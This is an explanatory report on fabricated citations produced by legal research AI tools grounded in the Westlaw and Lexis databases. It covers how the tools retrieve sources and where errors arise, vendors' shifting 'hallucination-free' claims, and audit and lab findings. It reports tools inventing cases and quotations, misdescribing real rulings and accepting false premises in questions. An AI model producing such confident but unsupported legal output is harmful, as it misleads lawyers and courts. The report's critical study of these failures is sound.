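# Fabricated Citations in Database-Grounded Legal Research Tools: Audits, Court Sanctions and Vendor Claims

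## How database-grounded legal research tools work, and what counts as a fabricated citation

Legal research tools that use generative AI answer plain-language questions in writing, with citations to cases and statutes. Some are closed-corpus tools, designed to answer from a fixed, curated collection of legal sources, such as the databases behind Westlaw (Thomson Reuters) and Lexis (LexisNexis), rather than from the open web or what a language model retained from its training. Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produce text by predicting likely next words, and they sometimes produce references to court decisions that no court issued. The problem became widely known in June 2023, when a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Vendors have offered the closed corpus as a remedy, but its effectiveness depends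 on how the tools work and which type of error is being considered.

### What a citation encodes

American courts, like others in the common-law tradition, treat earlier decisions as a source of law. Suppose a lawyer wants a judge to rule that a ferry company must give written notice before it cancels a ticket. Besides arguing that the rule is sensible, the lawyer needs a statute that sets it out or a decision that has applied it, ideally from a higher court whose rulings the judge must follow. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI research tools by researchers at Stanford and Yale, compares case law to a chain novel in which each judge adds a chapter to what earlier judges wrote. A citation lets the judge and the other side find and read the earlier decision.

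A legal citation identifies a court's opinion, its written explanation of a decision, by giving the place where a publisher printed it. Opinions appear in sets of books called reporters, and Georgetown Law Library explains that a citation consists of a volume number, an abbreviation for the reporter and a page number. In an example from Bowling Green State University, *Kriescher v. Fox Hills Golf Resort*, 384 F.3d 912, the opinion starts on page 912 of volume 384 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A reader can find the volume in a library, but most lawyers type the citation into Westlaw or Lexis to open the opinion. They can then use a citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, to check whether later decisions have overruled or questioned the case.

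Many real decisions have no reporter citation. Only a tiny fraction of federal trial-court opinions reach the printed reporters, according to Vanderbilt University. Some of the rest are in the databases under a vendor's own number, such as 2010 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 144868, and many are in no database at all. A failed search is therefore strong evidence against a citation to the *Federal Reporter* and weaker evidence against an unpublished ruling. A correctly formatted citation doesn't show that a case exists, because a model trained on a great many citations can reproduce the format for a case that doesn't.

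### From question to answer

Closed-corpus tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. Vendors publish few technical details of their own systems, but the general sequence is well known, and the ferry question can illustrate it.

A lawyer types, "Must a ferry operator give written notice before canceling a passenger's ticket?" The software turns this into a search query. Simple systems pick out keywords. More elaborate ones convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so a passage about "carriers" and "notification" can match a question about ferries and notice. Newer products add a planning stage before the search. LexisNexis (2025), for instance, announced a research agent that splits a prompt into separate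 legal questions and answers them from the company's content.

A large database will hold far more matching passages than a model can usefully process, so the software ranks them and keeps a few. Most retrieval systems rank passages by textual similarity rather than legal weight, so the closest match may come from the wrong state or from a decision that a later court overruled.

The software then combines the lawyer's question and the chosen passages into a prompt, typically with an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model writes its answer from this prompt. Magesh and colleagues call this an "open-book" setting. The model can still write something that is not in the passages, because its training still influences which words it predicts. Magesh and colleagues warn that when the passages conflict with a large amount of training text, the output may follow the training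 text.

Finally, the software matches citations in the answer to documents in the vendor's database and links each match to its document. It may also run the citator to put a warning beside any case that is no longer good law. Vendors do not always say what happens to a citation with no match. LexisNexis promised in its announcement that a Shepard's agent would "verify and link recognized legal citations", but did not explain what the user would see when the agent failed to recognize one.

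Both large vendors now sell checks that go further. In Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026), LexisNexis says its Shepard's Verify helps lawyers assess a citation's status, its quotations and whether the authority supports the point. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its Deep Research Verify checks whether cited Westlaw and Practical Law material supports a specific legal assertion. Neither description includes error rates.

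A link shows only that the database holds a document at that address, which may not be the cited case. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case at the same volume and page. For a few days in 2023, both databases carried the full text of an invented decision because the judge in *Mata* had attached it to the sanctions opinion as an exhibit. The companies then replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning on opinions that discuss suspected fabrications and aim to leave the suspect citations unlinked.

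A chatbot that doesn't search a database answers from patterns in its training data. If a user asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the chatbot will probably be right because the case is so famous, but for an obscure case it may give a plausible guess. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up the case and adds its record, including the date, to the prompt.

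A chatbot that searches the web also retrieves text before it writes, but it searches a different collection from a closed-corpus tool. Its passages may come from a court's own site, a law firm's blog, or a page where somebody has repeated a made-up case, and the chatbot does not ordinarily come with a citator. A closed corpus gives the vendor editorial control over what the search can return, but controlling what the model then writes is a separate problem.

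### Three kinds of error

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false output from a language model. It covers errors that differ a good deal in how easily a reader can catch them. Imagine a brief with this sentence in it:

> A ferry operator must notify passengers in writing before it cancels a ticket. *Harlow v. Tidewater Ferries*, 1204 F.3d 88 ("notice by word of mouth is no notice at all").

*Harlow* is a made-up example, and the third series of the *Federal Reporter* ends at volume 999. The sentence therefore contains a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case, statute or other authority that does not exist. Anyone can discover this in a minute by searching for the number in Westlaw or Lexis.

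Now suppose that *Harlow* were real, and that the court had ruled that a ferry operator must give notice but may do so over a loudspeaker. The brief's quotation is false because the words appear nowhere in the opinion, and finding this error requires searching the opinion's text. Without the quotation, the brief would still contain misrepresented authority, meaning that it cites a real source for a proposition the source does not support. To catch that, somebody has to read the opinion and compare the court's ruling with the brief, since the case exists and there are no quoted words to search for.

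Courts make roughly the same distinctions. UNC Law Library observes that they tend to recognize the plainer "fake case" and "fake quote from a real case" but find misstatements of real cases trickier. A LexisNexis representative gave the library a list of four types, which separates a wholly fictional citation from a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation. *Harlow v. Tidewater Ferries*, 384 F.3d 912, would be the second type, and a carelessly added link would open the golf-resort case. In both types, the named case does not exist and the citation is a fabrication. Getting one digit of a real case's page number wrong is a different kind of error, which lawyers were making long before they had AI.

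A closed database helps with some of these errors much more than others. Software can in principle catch an invented case by looking it up, because the database has no document for it. Software can also compare a quotation with the stored text of the opinion. But having only genuine opinions in the database does not by itself stop a model from misdescribing one of them.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

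Grounding means tying each statement in an answer to a source the system has retrieved. An answer can be correct without being grounded, and it can be wrong even with a citation after every sentence, so Magesh and colleagues score correctness and groundedness separately. They illustrate their categories with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court settled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. Their example of a wrong citation is *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision about the warnings police must give to suspects.

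| Answer | Correct? | Grounding | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Yes | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Yes | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Yes | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| There is no such right | No | Not scored | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Neither | Not scored | Incomplete |

The answer with no citation is true but of limited use to a lawyer, who needs an authority to cite in the brief. The answer that cites *Miranda* reaches the right conclusion but falsely claims that the case supports it. Under this scheme, a response is a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded, so a tool could have a high hallucination rate without fabricating any citations.

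Computer scientists generally use "grounded" more loosely, to describe an answer that sticks to the documents supplied to the model, whether or not those were the right documents. A faithful summary of a decision from the wrong jurisdiction would be grounded in this sense, but Magesh and colleagues would mark it misgrounded. A vendor that says its answers are grounded could mean either, and the looser standard is much easier to meet.

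Their audit has two examples of a wrong answer that cites a real source, both from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. In one, the researchers asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision of a federal court in Virginia, with a valid citation. Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion, and it was hardly notable, since it had been cited only once outside the history of the case itself. The tool may have retrieved it because of the shared name "Luther", though the researchers do not say so.

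The other answer, on abortion law, applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described *Casey* and had not been overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* was still good law would have missed the problem. Magesh and colleagues consider errors like these potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication because they are subtler. That seems right for a reasonably careful lawyer, who will look a case up but may not read all of it.

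### The products and what they search

Vendors change product names quickly, and audits and court orders often use names that have since been dropped. The dates and sources here for products launched up to January 2024 come from Magesh and colleagues.

- 2023: Thomson Reuters buys Casetext, the company behind CoCounsel, for $650 million. Casetext had built its research systems on OpenAI's GPT-4 model.
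- October 2023: LexisNexis introduces Lexis+ AI, with access to the company's case law, codes, rules, agency decisions, treatises and practical guidance.
- November 2023: Thomson Reuters introduces Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations together with its headnotes (short summaries of points of law) and KeyCite markers.
- January 2024: Thomson Reuters introduces Ask Practical Law AI. It searches only Practical Law, a library of more than 90,000 resources that the company's attorney editors create and curate, and not the full range of primary sources.
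- By 2024: vLex is selling Vincent AI, which won a law librarians' award that year, according to vLex's *AI that knows the law*.
- January 2025: LexisNexis releases Protégé, an assistant inside Lexis+ AI that works from LexisNexis content and the customer's own, as reported in LawFuel's *LexisNexis Introduces New AI Tool* (2025).
- August 2025: Thomson Reuters (2025) launches CoCounsel Legal. Its Deep Research feature plans and carries out research in several steps, using Westlaw and Practical Law.

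Most of these collections have since grown. The version of CoCounsel Legal that Thomson Reuters released in August 2026 runs on Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents and combines Westlaw and Practical Law with the customer's own documents. Two months later, the company added content from more than 100 countries and territories (Neilson, 2026, *New CoCounsel capability puts global research into one place*). Vincent now belongs to the legal software company Clio and draws on a firm's files on a matter as well as the law Clio publishes.

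LexisNexis has moved furthest from the original design. In February 2026 it replaced Lexis+ AI with Lexis+ with Protégé (LexisNexis, *General Availability of Lexis+ with Protégé Sets New Standard*, 2026). The company's product page, *Lexis+ AI*, describes a Legal AI mode that grounds its responses in LexisNexis sources and a General AI mode that also lets users bring in live web sources. In October 2026 the company added court dockets, litigation analytics and news, and lawyers can select the sources themselves or let the software choose.

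On Lexis, at least, "closed corpus" now describes a setting more than a product. A lawyer using Legal AI is working from a curated collection, but can leave it by switching to General AI with web search on. When a court order or news report names only the platform, readers may be unable to tell which of the two produced the error. On all three vendors' products, firms' own documents can also introduce material that no editor at the vendor has vetted, such as an old brief or an opponent's filing that contains an invented case.

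## What vendors promised and how the promises changed

Several legal AI vendors have reworded or dropped their early promises about hallucination. In a May 2026 LLRX article, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, compared archived copies of vendors' web pages with the current ones. He concluded that most vendors had overclaimed and eventually retreated, at least by implication. The main vendors had still been a bit more careful than he expected, since he had suspected them of selling their tools as free of hallucinations and later backing away.

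### The first promises

Casetext made the broadest claim, which covered every fact in an answer and not only the citations. According to Magesh and colleagues, the company advertised in 2023 that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because Casetext had restricted it to "known, reliable data sources", and that it would otherwise decline to answer. The claim holds only if a model given reliable sources describes them correctly, which is not guaranteed.

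vLex argued along the same lines. Ed Walters, an executive at the company, told LawNext (2023) that Vincent AI's answers "can only come from this list of results, which solves the hallucination problem." According to the ABA Journal, vLex said the tool gave answers with "no hallucinations" because it drew only on real legal materials, and that it would admit when it didn't know. The company's main marketing page for Vincent was narrower. Until mid-2024 it carried a promise to "ensure only real cases and materials are referenced". That rules out fabricated citations, but a tool could keep the promise and still get every holding wrong.

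Thomson Reuters paired its assurances with advice to check the results. In the company's late-2023 article *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, Erik Lindberg, a senior director of Westlaw product management, described hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". He also credited "checks and balances" in the software, but told lawyers to check the sources behind any answer and treat it as a starting point. Joel Hron, another Thomson Reuters executive, also combined assurance with caution in Legal Current's *Generative AI Insights from Joel Hron*. Asked whether the company's use of ChatGPT would produce fake citations as in *Mata*, he answered "No", then explained that retrieval "helps us reduce errors".

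By February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive was saying that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. Magesh and colleagues point out that this executive appeared to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations, while Lindberg's definition covers any plausible falsehood. A lawyer who read both statements could easily conclude that the near-zero rate applied to all plausible falsehoods.

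LexisNexis was cautious at first. In Today's General Counsel's *Lexis+ AI Transforms Legal Work but Does Not Hallucinate* (2023), its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, described the risk of hallucination as "minimal" rather than zero, despite the article's title. When the company released Lexis+ AI that October, it advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". It made its strongest claim in spring 2024, when Serena Wellen, a vice president of product management, wrote in a blog post that Lexis+ AI, unlike other vendors, delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the same post, she wrote that the company's promise "is not perfection", but that every linked citation is free of hallucination. She added that no generative AI tool from any provider can be 100% accurate.

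Magesh and colleagues found no empirical evidence behind any of the claims they reviewed from LexisNexis, Casetext and Thomson Reuters.

### What "linked" leaves out

The LexisNexis promise covers only linked citations. An invented case normally has no match in the database, so its citation gets no link and isn't covered. The 100% figure therefore describes the linking software more than the language model, and the way links are assigned makes it close to true.

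Lawyers who know what a missing link means can still treat it as a warning. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, Pfeifer said that a citation without a link is one the company "cannot validate" against its data, and that the product notifies the user of this. Wellen likewise advised users to review any unlinked citation. Both called such citations rare but gave no figure, so customers can't tell how often the model invents an authority and the linking step leaves it unlinked. The linking step can also fail, as it did in UNC Law Library's examples of invented cases linked to real ones.

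The promise does not cover quotations or holdings. Suppose again that *Harlow v. Tidewater Ferries* were a real decision allowing notice by loudspeaker. Lexis+ AI could link to it, invent a quotation from the court, and report that the court required written notice, and the citation would still be "hallucination-free" in the company's sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet this standard. The law firm Steptoe, discussing CoCounsel's linked citations, warns that a link "does not show that the source supports the sentence".

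The company's account of its own safeguards fits this reading. Wellen listed five checkpoints that every prompt goes through. Four of them concern search and ranking:

- a joint search by wording and by meaning;
- a boost for recent material;
- a ranking that uses Shepard's signals;
- a preference for important cases and courts.

These should make Lexis+ AI better than a system that ranks on textual similarity alone. The fifth checkpoint confirms that the cited cases are real, but no checkpoint compares a quotation or a description of a ruling with the text of the opinion. *Luther v. Locke*, the real decision that Lexis+ AI attributed to a fictional judge, would pass the fifth checkpoint.

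A reader could still take the slogan as a promise about whole answers. In the sentence with the 100% figure, Wellen also wrote that the tool grounds its responses in resources "that can be relied upon with confidence", and earlier in the post that the approach "ensures the answer contains verifiable facts". LawNext (2023) correctly described the citations as "hallucination-free" in its article on the October 2023 launch, but said in the headline that LexisNexis promised hallucination-free answers. Charlotin notes that at least one party in a U.S. case later quoted Wellen's opening paragraph to explain relying on Lexis+ AI.

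### The edited pages

Charlotin found that LexisNexis had changed this post. The current version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), has a new title and omits the original opening, in which Wellen recalled that the launch slogan had "raised some eyebrows". The company also reworded the central promise. A British version of the post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations* (LexisNexis), has a third wording of that promise.

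| Version | Adjective in the title | "Our promise is not perfection, but that…" |
|---|---|---|
| U.S., original | "Hallucination-Free" | "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free" |
| U.S., edited | "Trustworthy" | "all linked legal citations are verified and reliable" |
| UK | None | "all results have linked legal citations" |

The edited American promise may be no weaker than the original. Read narrowly, "hallucination-free" means only that the cited case exists, which a lawyer can test by looking it up. "Reliable" is vaguer, but a lawyer might reasonably think it also covers whether the case supports the point. The British wording drops any claim about accuracy, since an answer with one linked citation and three unlinked ones would satisfy it.

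The edited post is still dated May 3, 2024, so a visitor can't tell that anyone changed it. Its web address still contains the words "hallucination-free". Charlotin also found the original title and opening on LexisNexis's Australian site.

The other vendors he examined followed no single pattern. vLex replaced its "Safeguarding against hallucination" passage with advice to "trust but verify", and described how Vincent could help users verify. But in February 2025 it again contrasted Vincent with "general-purpose AI tools prone to hallucination", which leaves the impression that Vincent is not prone to it. In its later marketing of CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters spoke of reducing hallucinations and told users to verify everything, and did not repeat Casetext's flat denial. CourtAid, a smaller vendor, claimed in December 2023 to be "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination".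 That post was still online in 2026, though the company does not seem to have repeated the claim. The startup UnlikelyAI led with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025 and then dropped it.

Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, one of the earliest companies to sell generative AI to law firms, ever promised output free of hallucinations. The archive held too few usable pages for him to conclude much about Legora, another legal AI company, though he thought Legora had probably been careful too.

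He argues that before the Stanford audit, first released in 2024, an executive could plausibly have relied on engineers who said retrieval had solved the problem, and that this became much harder afterwards. The timing of vLex's change fits this account. But the audit may be only part of the reason vendors changed their promises, because the LexisNexis edit has no known date, UnlikelyAI was still making the claim a year later, and courts were meanwhile sanctioning lawyers in growing numbers.

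His method also misses a good deal because it covers only written marketing on the web. He suspects that sales staff and trainers were more optimistic in person, and the case that prompted his article offers some support for this. A lawyer who had filed invented case law described presentations and training sessions in which the vendor Eve gave assurances about its safeguards. By then, Eve's own website had a "Trust but Verify" feature.

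### Claims since 2025

The large vendors now mostly claim to reduce the risk of hallucination. In May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) listed ways in which Lexis+ AI "reduces" this risk, but still called the tool's citations "real, verifiable, and linked". That same month, Thomson Reuters (2025) stated that no AI system is "entirely free from the possibility of inaccuracies".

LexisNexis made its fullest statement that August. LexisNexis (2025) warned of fabricated citations, misrepresented authority and false quotations, and called the false quotations "especially insidious". The 2023 slogan had covered neither quotations nor misrepresented authority. The company advised users to trust only linked citations, but also to vet every linked citation thoroughly before using it. These two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile unless "trust" means only "believe that the case exists".

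In that announcement, LexisNexis said it was adding "At Risk" alerts, which flag a case that relied on another decision for a point of law that a later court overruled. The alerts should help with answers like the one that relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, but they do nothing about made-up quotations.

In Economist Enterprise's *The burden of proof*, an undated advertisement feature for LexisNexis, the company's chief technology officer, Greg Dickason, said of AI in legal work that "you can trust it more, but you can't trust it 100%". He added that "partially correct is probably more dangerous than wrong", a statement LexisNexis probably would not have paid to publish in 2023. Magesh and colleagues had raised much the same worry about misused real cases.

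Vendors have since come to favor the word "verified". The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026) lists verification among the features LexisNexis brought into a single prompt box on October 27, 2026, and in its release, as carried by Legal Futures, the company promises "integrated, verified legal work". The word can mean that software found the case, that the case is still good law, that the quotation matches, or that the case supports the argument. LexisNexis now sells checks that address all of these, so "verified" is better supported than "hallucination-free" was, but a customer still has to ask which checks ran on a given sentence.

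Some vendors still use the old vocabulary. NexLaw (2026), a smaller vendor, wrote in January of "the 99% hallucination-free performance expected by modern firms", which presents the number as a customer expectation, not a test result. Filevine markets an "anti-hallucination" feature for its research product, though it describes the aim as making verification "part of the work". vLex, by contrast, says in *Your Guide to Fact-Checking Generative AI* that lawyers who put AI-generated content in a court filing must check the quotations, the analysis and "that each citation actually exists". A lawyer who believed the company's 2023 statements would have had no reason to check that citations existed when using Vincent.

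### The figures vendors have published

Thomson Reuters gave the most detailed account of a vendor's own testing when it responded to the Stanford audit. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company put the accuracy of Westlaw AI-Assisted Research at "approximately 90%", much higher than the audit's score. It had tested the tool on hundreds of real-world research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreement.

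The test's design is sensible, and the kinds of questions customers ask are a fair basis for it. Taken at face value, Thomson Reuters' figure means that about one answer in ten was inaccurate. But the company did not give the exact number of questions or its standard for calling an answer accurate. It said it scored answers on helpfulness, comprehensiveness and relevance, among other things, and that errors "frequently appear alongside the right answer". The accuracy rate could change considerably depending on whether answers containing both counted as accurate. When asked if it would publish its tests, the company described early discussions of an industry consortium on benchmarks.

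In the same interview, Thomson Reuters said it had traditionally used "hallucinations" to mean fabrications, and that it "rarely" saw them in AI-Assisted Research, partly because the system draws only on the company's own content. It gave no rate, and it did not claim that restricting the system to this content had eliminated fabrications. It said that language models "all hallucinate, even when techniques such as Retrieval Augmented Generation are used." It argued that customers need not worry because lawyers who read the primary sources will catch the errors. That is probably right about most invented cases, but it relies on lawyers, rather than the tool, to catch them.

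Two months later Mike Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management, proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies". He reasoned that people often define "hallucination" narrowly as fabrication, which is only one type of error. The suggestion was helpful and not self-serving, since his company's product looks best under the narrow definition.

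Thomson Reuters gives a higher figure in *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, an undated article about two federal judges who withdrew rulings after staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity in drafting them. It credits "professional-grade" tools with "95%+ accuracy rates when built on curated legal databases", against 60–70% for public AI tools in legal research. The article does not define accuracy, describe a test set, state the number of questions or cite a study. The claim covers a class of tools, with Westlaw and Practical Law as examples of the databases, rather than a measured version of CoCounsel. The increase from 90% to 95% may reflect real improvement, but neither statement shows that the two figures measure the same thing.

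Charlotin considers Harvey more open, calling it "remarkably transparent" about its hallucination rate. Harvey claimed only that a version released in August 2024 had reduced the rate, and it published a benchmark on the subject that October. Charlotin's LLRX article does not report the rate, or the definition and test set used to measure it.

LexisNexis told Law360 in 2024 that its own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination" than the Stanford researchers had found. The 100% figure in Wellen's post applies only to linked citations and comes with no test set. The post's other numbers are about speed and hours saved. The more than 7,000 legal professionals mentioned in the October 2026 release took part in studies and focus groups about how lawyers use AI, and one of their complaints was a lack of verification.

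## How invented material gets through retrieval

A tool that works only from genuine law can still produce invented law, contrary to the assumption behind early vendor promises. Errors can enter at several points between the question and the answer. The table illustrates these points with the earlier question of whether a ferry operator must give written notice before it cancels a ticket.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What the lawyer might read |
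|---|---|---|
| Search | It misses the controlling case | A trial court's rule, with no mention of the state supreme court's decision on the same point |
| Search | It returns a similar but irrelevant doctrine | A rule about notice to cargo shippers, presented as a rule about passengers |
| Search | It returns a real passage that is no longer good law | A notice requirement that a later court abolished |
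| Writing | The model fills a gap from memory | A deadline, or a whole case, that appears in none of the passages |
| Writing | The model accepts a false premise in the question | An account of an exception that does not exist |
| Writing | The model invents a quotation while summarizing | Words in quotation marks that the court never wrote |
| No case search | The tool drafts from the user's own documents | Citations from the model's memory, or from an opponent's brief |

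The search failures mostly lead to misrepresented authority, because the search returns real documents. Fabricated citations are more likely when the model writes something that no retrieved passage contains, or when the tool doesn't search for cases.

Researchers have studied most of these failures in the laboratory. None of the experiments described here tested a commercial legal research product, and most used models that are older or smaller than the ones vendors now use. Their error rates are therefore not estimates for Westlaw or Lexis, but the experiments help explain how the failures happen.

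### Why searching for law is hard

On an ordinary search engine, a page that shares many words with the question is often a good answer, but a legal passage that does so may be useless to a lawyer for reasons its wording doesn't reveal. A passage about written notice to ferry passengers might come from another state, predate a new statute, or come from a trial court when higher courts have ruled the other way. The stage of the case at which the court ruled, called its procedural posture, also matters. A decision that a passenger's lawsuit may go forward doesn't establish that the ferry company broke the law.

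The right case may also share very few words with the question, because clients describe events and courts write about rules. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built two tests around this problem. In the first, each query is an invented set of facts from a bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, and the software must search roughly 900,000 passages for one that supports the right answer. The second has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law and about 1.8 million statute passages to search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between a question and its supporting passage averaged below 0.1 on both tests, compared with 0.27 on Natural Questions, a standard test that uses Wikipedia.

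The researchers then counted how often a search put the right passage in its top ten results. BM25, a widely used keyword method, did so for 5% of the bar exam questions. The embedding model E5-large-v2 did so for 7%, compared with 69% on Natural Questions. On the housing questions, BM25 found at least one relevant statute 41% of the time and E5-large-v2 51%, even though they had already limited each search to the correct state.

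The bar exam figures probably make the searches look worse than they were. Courts restate common rules in many opinions, so a search could return a good statement of the rule and get no credit because the researchers had chosen a different passage. A larger embedding model also did better than either of these searches. Still, the searches missed every relevant statute for about half of the housing questions, a poor result that repetition explains less well.

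Zheng and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Before searching, they had a language model identify the legal issues in the question and suggest rules that might apply, then added its output to the query. On the bar exam questions, this raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points for BM25 and 9 for E5-large-v2. The planning stages vendors have added to their research products may help for similar reasons.

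Even an imperfect search can make answers much more accurate. With retrieved statutes in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 72% of the housing questions correctly, about 24 percentage points more than without them. On the bar exam questions, however, it struggled to apply even the passages the researchers had identified as correct.

### Missed, irrelevant and outdated cases

A missed case is hard to notice. The answer may cite three real decisions and describe each accurately, but omit a fourth that controls the outcome. A citator may not reveal the omission, because the three decisions may still be good law in their own courts. The lawyer has to already know about the fourth decision or find it by other means.

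Irrelevant cases are easier to spot, at least for someone who opens them. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested searches of Canadian case law with 532 questions that an AI model had written from real decisions. Law students and a paralegal supplied the reference answers. In one question, a person's former partner kept entering the house after being told to stay out. Two of the systems tested returned a passage about police who entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both situations involve entering a home uninvited, but the question is about punishing an intruder and the passage is about the limits on police. A third system returned a passage about violence against a partner in an apartment stairwell, which didn't discuss entry.

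The best system in that study put a bit under half of the relevant documents in its top ten. As with the bar exam test, this figure somewhat understates the system's usefulness, because experts who reviewed the results for 30 of the questions judged that a fair number of the documents marked wrong were relevant. But the scoring was also lenient, since it largely ignored whether a decision was current and how much authority the court had, both of which matter to lawyers.

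Better text matching can't solve the problem of outdated law. Overruling an opinion doesn't change its text, and the overruling decision is a separate document. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that similarity search cannot represent such relationships, however good the similarity measure is. The paper also describes a shift from earlier legal AI, which typically made up entire citations, to systems with retrieval, which tend to cite real documents that are out of date or stripped of necessary context.

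Commercial tools have an advantage because they can use citator data to rank results, as LexisNexis does. This should remove many overruled cases. This filtering is less reliable when a valid opinion describes an overruled one, as in the *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* answer.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

A research tool should tell the user when a search finds nothing useful. Casetext and vLex both advertised that their products would do this. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models decline to answer when the retrieved text is insufficient.

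A set of passages counts as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

The researchers took about 1,450 questions from three general-knowledge tests and had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, sort them by whether the accompanying passages were enough to answer them. Gemini's labels had matched human labels 93% of the time on a deliberately difficult set of 115 examples. The researchers then gave the questions and passages to several models and graded each response as correct, wrong or a refusal to answer.

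Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models less likely to decline. The researchers reported these refusal rates:

| Model | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this decline is intended, since a model doesn't need to refuse when the retrieved passages contain the answer. More worryingly, the models often gave wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. They also made mistakes when the passages contained the answer, so a perfect search wouldn't have eliminated the errors.

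Blocking answers whenever the passages are insufficient would also block many correct ones, because the leading models were still right in 35–62% of those cases. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no, which gave it a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Joren and colleagues raised the proportion of correct answers among those given by 2–10% by combining a sufficiency check with the model's own confidence rating to decide when to answer. Training models to respond "I don't know" worked less well, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

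In legal research, even a correct answer from the model's memory leaves the lawyer without an authority to cite. If the retrieved passages on ferry cancellations don't settle the notice question, the model may state a rule from its training and support it with an invented case that isn't in the database. This seems to be the most direct way for a closed-corpus tool to fabricate a citation. Whether the user sees the invented case depends on the linking and checking steps that follow.

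A lawyer's question can also contain a false premise. For example, a lawyer might ask which passengers are exempt from a written-notice rule that does not exist. The search will probably return passages about passengers and notice, and the model may use them to describe an exemption. Magesh and colleagues tested this kind of question by asking Lexis+ AI about the opinions of a fictional judge.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested legal systems that pair a search method with a language model. Their questions covered Luxembourg's civil code and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and some contained false premises. In one, they asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered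 as if it did.

A legal expert then wrote a separate set of 142 questions, which the researchers put to six of the systems. On the 26 GDPR questions with a false premise, the best system gave three answers (12%) with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, and the worst gave 14 (54%). These rates are based on few questions, and some answers may have failed because of a claim unrelated to the premise. The two systems that used GPT-5, the newest model in the study, had rates of 23% and 31%, which suggests that a better model had not solved the problem by itself.

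### Errors made with the right case in hand

In a second version of their Canadian test, Zhao and colleagues gave the models passages only from the documents the experts had used for their answers. An AI grader still found that the passages did not support 20–25% of the models' claims. The researchers looked at 25 of the unsupported claims from the best-scoring model and classed 58% as hallucinations and the rest as reasonable background or concluding remarks. Going by that small sample, about 12% of the model's claims were hallucinations even with the right documents.

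A lawyer could easily read past these errors. The models misapplied legal tests, confused a general rule with a court's ruling on particular facts, and attributed points to the wrong document. One type of error was confusing "shall not" with "may not", which can change what a law requires.

If a model puts a slip like that inside quotation marks, the result is a false quotation. A language model predicts the words of a quotation as it predicts any others, instead of copying them. It may reproduce a sentence exactly, tidy it up, or write a new one that sums up the opinion better than any the judge wrote. None of these experiments counted false quotations separately, so they give no rate for them. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court decision, as an example of hallucination by a retrieval-based system.

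Misdescribed rulings are harder to catch automatically than false quotations. Demir and Canbaz (2026) found in *When Citations Mislead?* that models used as checkers sometimes approved unsupported claims even when given the full opinion.

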